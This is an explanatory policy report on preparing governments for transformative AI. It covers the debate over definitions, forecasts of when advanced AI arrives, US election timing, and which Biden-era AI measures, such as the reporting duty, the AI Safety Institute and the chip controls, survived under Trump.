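# Preparing governments for transformative AI: the decisions to be made and who will make them

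## What does it mean for a government to prepare for transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers disagree about whether and when anyone will build it, and governments have little agreed advice on what to do in the meantime. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an interview published by the New York Times on 4 March 2025, the columnist Ezra Klein pressed Ben Buchanan, formerly the top adviser on AI in the Biden White House, on the lack of agreed advice. People in AI companies and former officials had been telling Klein that AI able to beat humans at almost any cognitive task would arrive in a couple of years, during Donald Trump's term, and that the country was not ready.

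Buchanan replied that his team had not expected the technology to arrive while Joe Biden was in office, so it had built a foundation that the next administration would need, whoever ran it. He named the AI Safety Institute, a federal office for testing advanced models, and the rules against exporting the most capable AI chips to China. He thought the chip rules were a special case, a measure so robustly good that the government could adopt it early and gain time. He urged humility about the rest, because a person can extrapolate the trends and conclude that something enormous is close without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028.

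Klein found this frustrating. He complained that people say perhaps the most important technology in history is two or three years off, but they become vague when he asks what to do about it. By his account, the Biden team had done very little to hold the technology back. Everything was voluntary, and the government had asked the companies only for safety data. "Is this policy debate about anything?" he asked. Ten days later, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) took up the same complaint in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*.

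Buchanan has a point, since acting on a guess can do harm. But a government that is unsure which policy is right should still have the means to carry one out. Preparation is mostly the work of answering practical questions about those means. A government with no view on whether to halt a dangerous model can still find out whether the law would let it, who would sign the order and how long the company would have to comply.

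### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Klein and Buchanan talked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or beats people at almost all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all of it, which is close to the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Both terms describe what a machine can do, whereas "transformative AI" describes its effect on the world, however the machine works. Holden Karnofsky set out the term for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and he meant it to be looser than the other two.

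A government could therefore face transformative AI without AGI. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms new hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, speeding up technology about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The same system might be unable to run a shop or argue a case in court, so nobody would call it AGI. New drugs, materials and weapons would still arrive faster than regulators and the defence ministry could adapt. A cabinet that waited for a company to announce AGI before preparing would be too late.

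How would anyone know that the threshold had passed? Karnofsky saw the difficulty and added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of all wages.
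- It could itself be the main driver, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

He conceded that this still left plenty of room for judgement. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) takes the objection further, arguing that even if AI outperforms people in a wide range of jobs, it is far from obvious what would make the resulting change "comparable to the industrial revolution". Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it.

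That vagueness is tolerable for a funder choosing research topics, but it is a practical problem for a government, because officials like to plan around triggers. A trigger is an observable condition that sets off a measure, with both agreed beforehand. "Transformative AI has arrived" is a poor trigger, since historians might agree on it only decades later. A test result or a share of wages could work, though each captures only part of what makes AI transformative.

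American official documents can confuse readers because the executive branch uses "Super Intelligence", with capitals, to mean AI in general, while researchers use the lower-case term for a machine far beyond human ability. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The White House published it as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). BusinessToday's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which covers whatever US law already counts as AI, meaning a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That would seem to include a bank's credit-scoring program. Tom's Hardware pointed out the clash with researchers' usage in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*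 (2026).

### What nobody knows yet

A flood agency can use a century of gauge readings to estimate the chance that a river will rise next spring. AI policymakers have no comparable record. They work under deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky gave two figures too far apart for a finance ministry to budget on. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and called that view moderately robust, but the figure he was highly confident a thorough investigation would support was 1%.

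A government can look for a robust option, meaning a measure that does acceptably well in many different futures, though it may be best in none. Buchanan made roughly this claim about the chip controls.

It helps to ask separately what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how fast they will spread through the economy, because a government can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

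Which abilities AI develops matters because different parts of government would have to respond. AI that can do scientific research is a problem for the drug regulator and the defence ministry, while AI that can do office work is one for the labour ministry and the tax authority. When transformative AI will arrive remains disputed. Buchanan, by Lee's account, thought it likely before the end of the decade, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, objected that Klein was far too certain it was imminent.

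The third gets the least attention, and it was the one Klein chose when he had to answer his own question. Three days after the Buchanan interview came out, the economist Tyler Cowen recorded an episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), in which he asked Klein what the federal government should do to prepare for AGI. Klein used drug development as his example. He expected that within five to ten years AI tools would propose molecules with a much better chance of getting through trials. Those molecules would pile up, because each would still need laboratory animals, human volunteers and staff at the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Earlier in the conversation he had recalled researchers working on a broad coronavirus vaccine who spent much of their time trying to find monkeys to test it on. He argued that AI would first produce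 much more of something, and that the surplus would overwhelm a bottleneck somewhere.

Cowen expected faster effects. Midjourney, which makes image-generating software, had eight people at the peak of its innovation, and he saw no reason why significant parts of government could not run with far fewer staff directing AI systems. Klein agreed in theory but doubted that it would work in 2027 at the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions.

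Neither man could prove his timetable, but Klein's example shows a gap that the definitions hide, between what AI *could* do (Karnofsky's jobs test) and what it brings about (his short definition). Drug trials, building permits, hiring rules and habit all slow the use of AI, so systems might be able to do half the world's paid work for years before they did it. Governments control many of these sources of delay. They cannot set the date on which a company trains a powerful model, but they can decide which delays to shorten and which to keep because they protect people.

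### Preparing, regulating and using AI

A government is prepared for transformative AI when it has the information, people, legal powers and worked-out options it needs before events force a decision. Suppose a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general models) is selling a model that attackers are using to break into hospital networks. The minister responsible needs someone in government who has tested the model, or can do so by that evening, and who understands the results. She also needs a law that allows someone to order the model's withdrawal, a draft of that order, and some idea of which hospitals rely on the model and would lose access to it.

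A response capability is a specific thing that a government must be able to do in a crisis, such as ordering the withdrawal of a deployed model. It depends on state capacity, which is the staff, information, money and legal powers a government has for acting. Legal powers carry a risk because officials who take control of a powerful system in an emergency may not give it back. This could lead to power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting control over decisions that many people and institutions used to share. A government working out its emergency options therefore also has to plan how the emergency will end.

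Preparing for transformative AI overlaps with regulating it, but the two are different. Regulation imposes duties on companies or users, and some of those duties also prepare the government, as when companies must report their accidents and officials learn from the reports. But a legislature can impose a duty that no one has the staff to check, and a government can hire testers and draft emergency orders without regulating anyone. In November 2026, members of both parties in the US House of Representatives founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rapid-response body that will draw on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community to assess the causes when AI systems malfunction. This is preparation without regulation, but it is limited because a caucus is an informal group of legislators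 and cannot compel a company to hand over its records. Some critics think the focus on AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the AI already in use, as the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues in *The AGI Mythology*.

People also confuse preparing for AI with using it in public services. In early 2025, some defenders of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's campaign to shrink the federal workforce, said the cuts were preparation for AGI. Cowen guessed that perhaps a fifth of those involved believed this. On Conversations with Tyler, Klein objected that a government must first decide what it wants the AI to do, and that the department was breaking things no AI was about to fix. People he knew at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who had been recovering money for scam victims, were losing their jobs just as he expected AI to make scams much easier.

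Klein's example suggests that a government can adopt AI and become less prepared for it in the same month. He also called the old civil service rules archaic, and said they made it much too difficult to hire, fire or reorganise. Some of the people who lost their jobs had taken a long time to recruit because they needed special exemptions for higher pay. A government that wants AI specialists at short notice would presumably face the same obstacle.

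### How Washington decides

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the US federal government holds many of the relevant powers. The president can act alone through an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that rests on powers he already has under the Constitution or existing law. The next president can cancel it just as easily. Biden signed his main AI order in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) lists the elimination of Biden's AI policies among Trump's achievements. A statute, which both chambers of Congress must pass, stands until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and force a vote. If the president vetoes a bill, it becomes law only if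 two-thirds of those voting in each chamber back it again. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats in the Congress that meets in January 2027. They will control both chambers but still need Republican votes to pass almost any AI law, and many more of them if Trump vetoes it.

Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces, nearly every year, so lawmakers attach other measures to it. The legal definition of AI that Trump borrowed for "Super Intelligence" became law this way. It comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which was one division of a larger law dated 1 January 2021, according to US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. That law was the year's defence act, which Congress passed over Trump's veto. He can rename the technology inside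 the executive branch, but only Congress can change the statutory definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to draft a new definition for the president.

The chip controls may take the same route. Biden's team imposed them through rules of the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 model to approved Chinese customers. A measure that suits many technological futures can still fail to outlast a change of president. At the start of December 2026, members of both parties were trying to write chip limits into the new defence bill, and Lau and colleagues report that one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

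American states pass AI laws too, but a federal law or order can preempt them, meaning that it overrides state laws on the same matter. Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at what the White House calls the inconsistent and costly results of varying state laws. Congress has more room than a president because it can either displace state rules altogether or set a minimum standard and let states go further. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was taking the second approach in her revision of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. According to an account cited by Lau and colleagues, her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

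## Who would be in office when it arrives?

Donald Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from being elected again. Some forecasters expect a large step towards transformative AI before he leaves office. Others expect the most capable systems around the middle of the century, after six more presidential elections. Forecasters usually state a median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Published medians range from 2027 to 2050, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events.

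### What the forecasters predict

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). On 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. A third author, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

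One of the group's methods extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over unaided work. He thinks this gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. But nobody knows the present speed-up well. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times in one study, though it thought those figures were too low. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030, so the milestone could fall in Trump's term or his successor's depending on how much today's tools help programmers.

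The August forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. That makes them awkward for officials to use, because officials' own actions could make the dates wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a far more demanding event. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it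 in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The experts behind those figures disagreed a lot. An earlier report on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), attributed about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The panel may be too cautious. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cautions, about all surveys of this kind, that forecasting AI takes different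 skills from building it.

The same experts expected AI to have large effects before AGI arrives. On average, they gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with agriculture in importance, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Together, these make about a one in three chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture ten years before their median date for AGI. This forecast may be more relevant than the AGI date to a government preparing for transformative AI.

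Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects forecasts of when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, a qualifying system must pass a Turing test (converse so well that judges take it for a person), show robotic skills and score highly on two sets of test problems. Longterm Wiki's copy of the question shows a median of April 2033 as of late February 2026, while an undated copy of Metaculus's question list shows 8 November 2030. For an easier version of the question, about "weakly general" AI, the same list shows 3 September 2027, with a middle range from September 2026 to November 2029. In July 2025, the median on that easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was 2 May 2027.

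OpenAI has also published a date, but as a target. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called an automated AI researcher an internal goal for March 2028 and said the company may miss it, according to the news site The Gentle Light. Officials can see from the target what the company is trying to build, but it comes with no estimate of how likely the company is to succeed.

A company could have an automated coder for its own use years before anyone sold a system that met the Forecasting Research Institute's test. It could also automate much of its research without building anything that passed Metaculus's robotics requirement. People who follow the subject closely often expect one event early and another late. A reader commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for instance, expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did, but AI that matches top experts at nearly everything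 later. A minister who hears "2028" or "2050" therefore needs to know which event the date refers to.

She should also expect the answer to change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks when well-known forecasters expect AGI. Only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 made it earlier.

### The political calendar

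| Date | Country | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | United States | The 120th Congress meets, with Democrats in control of both chambers |
| April 2027 | France | Presidential election. Emmanuel Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term, and his successor takes over in May |
| Autumn 2027 | China | The Communist Party's five-yearly congress picks its leadership. The state presidency comes up for renewal in March 2028 |
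| 7 November 2028 | United States | Election for the presidency, the whole House and a third of the Senate |
| January 2029 | United States | The 121st Congress meets on 3 January, and a new president takes office on 20 January |
| By August 2029 | United Kingdom | Latest date for a general election, though the governing party can change prime minister at any time |
| 20 January 2033 | United States | The following presidential term begins |

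China may not get a new leader in the autumn of 2027, because it sets no limit on the number of terms its president may serve, but France is certain to get a new president. If the automated coder arrived in mid-2028, Trump would be in his last months in office, the British parliament would have about a year left to run, and the French president would be one year into a five-year term.

### A worked example

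A median can be turned into rough odds for each presidency. The simplest way is to assume that the chance of arrival, if it has not happened yet, is the same every year. Then

P(by t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

where t is the number of years from December 2026 and m is the number of years to the median. When t equals m, the formula gives one half, as it should. For a mid-2028 median, m is about 1.57. January 2029 is about 2.13 years away, so the chance of arrival before the next president takes office is 1 − 2^(−2.13/1.57), or 61%.

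| Median | Before January 2029 | January 2029 to January 2033 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Mid-2030 | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| Mid-2050 | 6% | 10% | 84% |

These percentages are illustrative, and none of the forecasters has endorsed them. They show that a median date leaves much uncertainty about who will be in office. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 should still allow about a 39% chance that the event happens under a later president. Lifland's median of mid-2030 gives the three periods nearly equal odds. Even a median of 2050 leaves roughly a one-in-six chance that the event happens within about six years.

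The assumption of a constant chance does not match the forecasters' own numbers. With a 2050 median, the formula gives a 25% chance by 2036, but the institute's experts did not give 25% until 2039, so the bottom row probably overstates the early risk. Halstead's forecast departs from the formula in the other direction. A constant chance that gives his 60% by January 2030 would give about 90% by January 2035, but he gave 80% because he thought the group's model was too confident.

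The rows also refer to different events, since the first two medians are for the automated coder and the third is for AGI. The experts' median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. Accounting for the chance that it doesn't lowers the first two figures in the bottom row to about 5% and 8%.

### Why arrival may span several governments

The table shows arrival as a single moment, but a model is trained and used inside the company before its release, and its economic effects come later still. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before releasing it, from 24 February to 7 April 2026. Nathan Gardels wrote that summer, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, that even after the release only a handful of trusted companies and governments had access, because of the model's skill at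 finding software vulnerabilities.

Suppose a company finishes training an automated coder in September 2028. Trump is president, but Congress is away campaigning and only a few officials know the model exists. The company uses it through the autumn to speed up its own research. The election is on 7 November, and the new president takes office 74 days later with a team that has never seen the test results. The company releases a successor model in the spring of 2029. Employers take two or three years to reorganise around it, so the Congress elected in November 2030 is the first to face large job losses, if there are any. Whoever takes office as president in January 2033 has to deal with some of the effects on wages and tax revenue.

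Each of these office-holders could truthfully say that AI "arrived" while someone else was in office. They would also face different decisions. Trump could still affect who gets to use the model and how well the company protects it from theft, whereas the president in 2033 would be dealing with its consequences. Earlier office-holders would have more room to act but may have less evidence that they need to.

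The gap between milestones could also be short. Halstead thinks the gap between the automated coder and AI as good as the top human experts is quite unlikely to exceed five years once AI starts helping to design and make hardware. In some of his simulated futures the gap is only about six months, and a single president might face almost everything except AI's slow spread through the economy.

### The Congress that voters chose in November 2026

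Provisional results on 4 November showed at least seven Republican Senate seats changing hands, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). The final number was nine, the most since 1958 according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). This gives Democrats a 56 to 44 Senate majority.

A recount in Minnesota has raised the Democrats' House total from 259 seats to 260. CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset* projects 173 for the Republicans. Minnesota's canvassing board was due to certify the result on 8 December, according to FOX 9's *Jake Johnson continues to lead in Minnesota's 1st Congressional District* (2026), and Louisiana holds runoffs for the last two seats on 12 December. The Democrats' House win is their biggest since 1990, according to The Korea Times'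 *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

With these numbers, Democrats need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. To override a veto, they need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans if everyone votes. Before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he later said he might work with the party on healthcare. Hearings and investigations don't need the president's signature, so the new majority can question AI companies from its first week.

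It is unclear whether the new Congress will spend much time on AI. The Democrats' plan for their first 100 days centres on living costs and oversight of the Trump administration. On 1 December their senators chose Chuck Schumer as majority leader over Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen had argued for new leadership but said the two would hardly differ over those 100 days, according to NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026). Some members want to act on AI much sooner. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI development as the top item for "Day 1", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Jace Yarbrough, a newly elected Texas Republican, talks of beating China on AI investment.

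The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, collected polls that seem to conflict on how much AI and data centres matter to voters. In October a New York Times/Siena poll found that under 1% of the electorate considered them the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In Gallup's polling they ranked tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. Yet in NBC's exit polls 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

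Most of the difference comes from how the polls asked their questions. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call half a dozen issues major factors. The exit polls also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of local electricity bills and land use. Ohio voters passed 21 local measures restricting data centres, and someone who voted for one may have no opinion about superintelligence. When asked about the economy, most voters said inflation was a hardship for them, and those who felt worse off backed Democrats, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*.

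Voters who called AI a crucial or major factor were more likely to choose the Democrat in those races. This does not show that concern about AI changed the result of any race, because Democrats were already more likely to name it (65%, compared with 39% of Republicans, according to NBC figures reported by MeriTalk). On this evidence, concern about AI is widespread but decided very few votes in 2026.

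### Will the 2028 primaries matter more than the general election?

Gardels expects 2028 to be the first "AI election", fought over how to regulate the technology and share the wealth it produces. Some people who worry about AI risk think the decisive votes will come earlier that year, in the primaries, when each party's voters choose its candidate. By November, Americans will in practice be choosing between two people. If both have promised to speed AI up, or neither has thought about it, voters who care about the subject won't be able to choose between them on it.

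Trump cannot run in 2028, so neither party will have a sitting president on the ballot. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028*, published in May 2026, treats open and bitter primaries in both parties as nearly certain. Primaries have more candidates and fewer voters than general elections, and the candidates are still hiring advisers and working out what they believe. Those who take a public position on AI tend to recruit people who share it, and some of those people will later run federal agencies.

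The likely candidates already disagree within each party, which is what the argument needs:

- Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, signed the first US state law on frontier models, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. He wants families to own shares in the AI economy but opposes a one-off tax on billionaires.
- Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, also a Democrat, has proposed halting new data centres until Congress passes protections for workers and a system for reviewing models before release.
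- Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used part of his victory speech in November to attack "the titans of Silicon Valley".
- Vice President JD Vance warned as a senator that premature regulation could shield established companies from competition.
- Josh Hawley, another Republican, has a Senate bill that would make AI developers liable for more of the harm they cause.
- Senator Ted Cruz supports a public wealth fund but warns against direct government ownership of AI companies.

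Some of these people may not run, and two years is long enough for any of them to change position.

One objection is that AI is unlikely to decide a primary when under 1% of voters call it their top issue. Supporters of the argument reply that opinion can change within weeks, as it did over Covid in early 2020, and Axios predicts anti-AI candidates in both parties. That is possible, but the economy still dominated the midterms after a year of widely reported AI incidents.

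Campaigning on AI could also backfire. Once a leading Democrat makes AI safety a signature issue, Republicans have a reason to oppose it, and the gap between the parties' voters is already 26 points. If AI becomes a partisan question, the general election will do more than the primaries to settle it.

Candidates' statements in a primary don't reliably predict what they will do in office. Trump's White House prefers to let companies regulate themselves, but after Mythos it called for voluntary vetting of models like it before their public release, according to Gardels. A president who had never mentioned AI in a debate might respond similarly to a serious incident.

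The early primaries are in the first months of 2028, and Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder is around the middle of that year. If he is right, voters in November will know things about AI that primary voters did not, and whoever wins will take over a situation Trump has already been handling for months.

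## What survives when a new administration disagrees about AI?

The president who takes office in January 2029 will inherit Trump's AI policies and may want to undo them. The handover from Biden to Trump on 20 January 2025 is the best guide to what would happen. Buchanan, the Biden adviser who spoke to Klein, had said his team was leaving its successors the AI Safety Institute and the chip export rules, and both still exist in some form. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order within hours of taking office but left Biden's national security memorandum on AI in force until June 2026.

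### What each side believed

Biden set out his view of AI in executive order 14110 of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). He wrote that AI held "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and that the country could have the benefits only if it dealt with the risks, which ranged from fraud, discrimination and lost jobs to threats to national security. He wanted developers to test systems before anyone used them and unions to have a say in how AI entered the workplace. He also wanted to stop dominant firms from using their hold on chips, computing power and data against smaller rivals.

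His national security memorandum, NSM-25, followed a year later. It aimed for the United States to lead in developing safe and trustworthy AI, use the best systems for its own security, and build international agreement on how to govern AI, according to *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Three days after his inauguration, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump credited the American lead in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs, and wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Biden had told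 agencies to make AI policy serve equity and civil rights, which Trump's team regarded as such an agenda.

Vice President JD Vance made the argument at an international summit in Paris in February 2025, where he said the AI future would "not be won by hand-wringing about safety". *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) quotes this line as the clearest sign of the change in tone. Vance argued that heavy regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off. He was suspicious of large companies that asked for safety rules, because the rules might protect them from competitors.

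The AI Action Plan of July 2025 turned these views into a programme. It described a race for global dominance, mainly against China, and *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes its call to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Under the same plan, officials were also to test frontier models for national security risks and fund research on how to understand and control them.

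Neither side thought AI was harmless or wanted to stop it. They disagreed most about how much harm delay would do. A month of testing seems worthwhile if the main danger is that unchecked systems will hurt people, but risky if the main danger is that China will develop powerful AI first. In the second case, a rule that slows only American companies also seems to help China. After January 2025, measures that served the competition with China tended to survive, while requirements on American companies tended not to.

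### What happened to each measure

Order 14110 placed its heaviest duty on the companies training the largest models, which had to report to the government. Biden told the Commerce Department to impose this duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct and survey industry for national defence. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the main model threshold in 10^6 seconds, or just under 12 days.

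A company above the threshold had to disclose what it was training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws, or copying itself. The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

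Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with one line, item (ggg) in a long list of revocations, between an order on Covid vaccination rules and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening of the revocation order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. In the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump later put the total revoked at 78 orders and memoranda. The reporting duty also ended, because no final rule or AI statute supported it.

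Revoking an order doesn't automatically undo what agencies did while it was in force, so Trump needed order 14179. In it, he told his advisers to review everything done under Biden's order and had agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

The budget office took 70 days to replace the Biden guidance with a new memo, M-25-21 (Bateyko and Levy, 2025, *One Bad NOFO?*). The memo kept much of the old content in shorter form. Agencies kept their chief AI officers, their public inventories of AI systems and extra checks for uses that could seriously affect people. The office had little choice but to issue a replacement, because Congress had required guidance of this sort in laws of 2020 and 2022.

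Neither Biden's AI memo nor Trump's covers federal grants, through which agencies pay states, universities and local bodies for work that may involve AI, so this weakness survived the change of administration. Bateyko and Levy reviewed 40,514 grant notices from 2009 to 2024 and found only nine programmes with AI-specific conditions or criteria for judging applicants. They describe housing officials who bought security cameras with a federal crime-prevention grant and used facial recognition to watch their own tenants. The housing department could do nothing because no grant condition forbade it.

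In 2025 the AI Safety Institute was an office inside the Commerce Department with no statute of its own. NSM-25 had made it the government's primary contact with AI developers, according to Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024). Its director left in February 2025, and in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff kept testing American models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and in September they began publishing unflattering evaluations of Chinese models, starting with DeepSeek.

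Biden's chip controls lasted too, with changes. Siddiqui and colleagues trace them to 2020, in Trump's first term, and count four expansions under Biden. Trump tightened them in April 2025 and then loosened them, most visibly by allowing the H200 sales to China. His officials rejected Biden's last addition, the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into three groups and capped how many advanced chips most of them could buy. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

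An agency that wants to repeal a rule must usually publish a proposal, take public comments and be ready to defend its reasons in court, which can take a year or more. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from most of that procedure. The same exemption had allowed Biden's team to write the diffusion rule quickly.

Six days before he left office, Biden also signed order 14141, which offered federal land to companies building very large AI data centres if they supplied clean power. Trump left the order in place for six months, then replaced it in July 2025 with one that dropped the clean-energy condition and favoured gas, coal and nuclear power. The government still offered federal land, and the Energy Department picked four sites that month.

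| Measure | Legal form | What happened | Days after 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | Executive order | Trump revoked it | 0 |
| Reports on the largest models | Duty under order 14110, with no final rule | Ended with the order | 0 |
| Guidance on using and buying AI | Budget-office memos, partly required by statute | The office replaced them and kept much of the content | 73 |
| Diffusion rule | Export rule | Commerce dropped it before companies had to comply | 113 |
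| AI Safety Institute | Office inside Commerce, without its own statute | Commerce renamed it, and testing continued | 134 |
| Data-centre siting | Executive order 14141 | Trump replaced it but kept the offer of federal land | 184 |
| NSM-25 | Presidential memorandum | Trump replaced it | 501 |
| Chip controls on China | Export rules under a 2018 statute | Trump tightened some and loosened others | Still in force |
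| Legal definition of AI | Statute of 2020 | Unchanged | Still in force |

### How much did the security memorandum change?

Biden wrote NSM-25 because order 14110 required him to, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Trump revoked that order and gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's security memoranda to rescind. Surprisingly, NSM-25 stayed in force for more than 16 months after the order ended, until Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026.

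Commentators disagreed about how much the replacement memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The privacy group EPIC titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). But Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change" in his assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

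Horowitz is right about the general principles. Trump kept commanders responsible for how their forces use AI, required testing before and during use, and told agencies to hire technical staff and find more computing power. Biden's memorandum had covered all of this.

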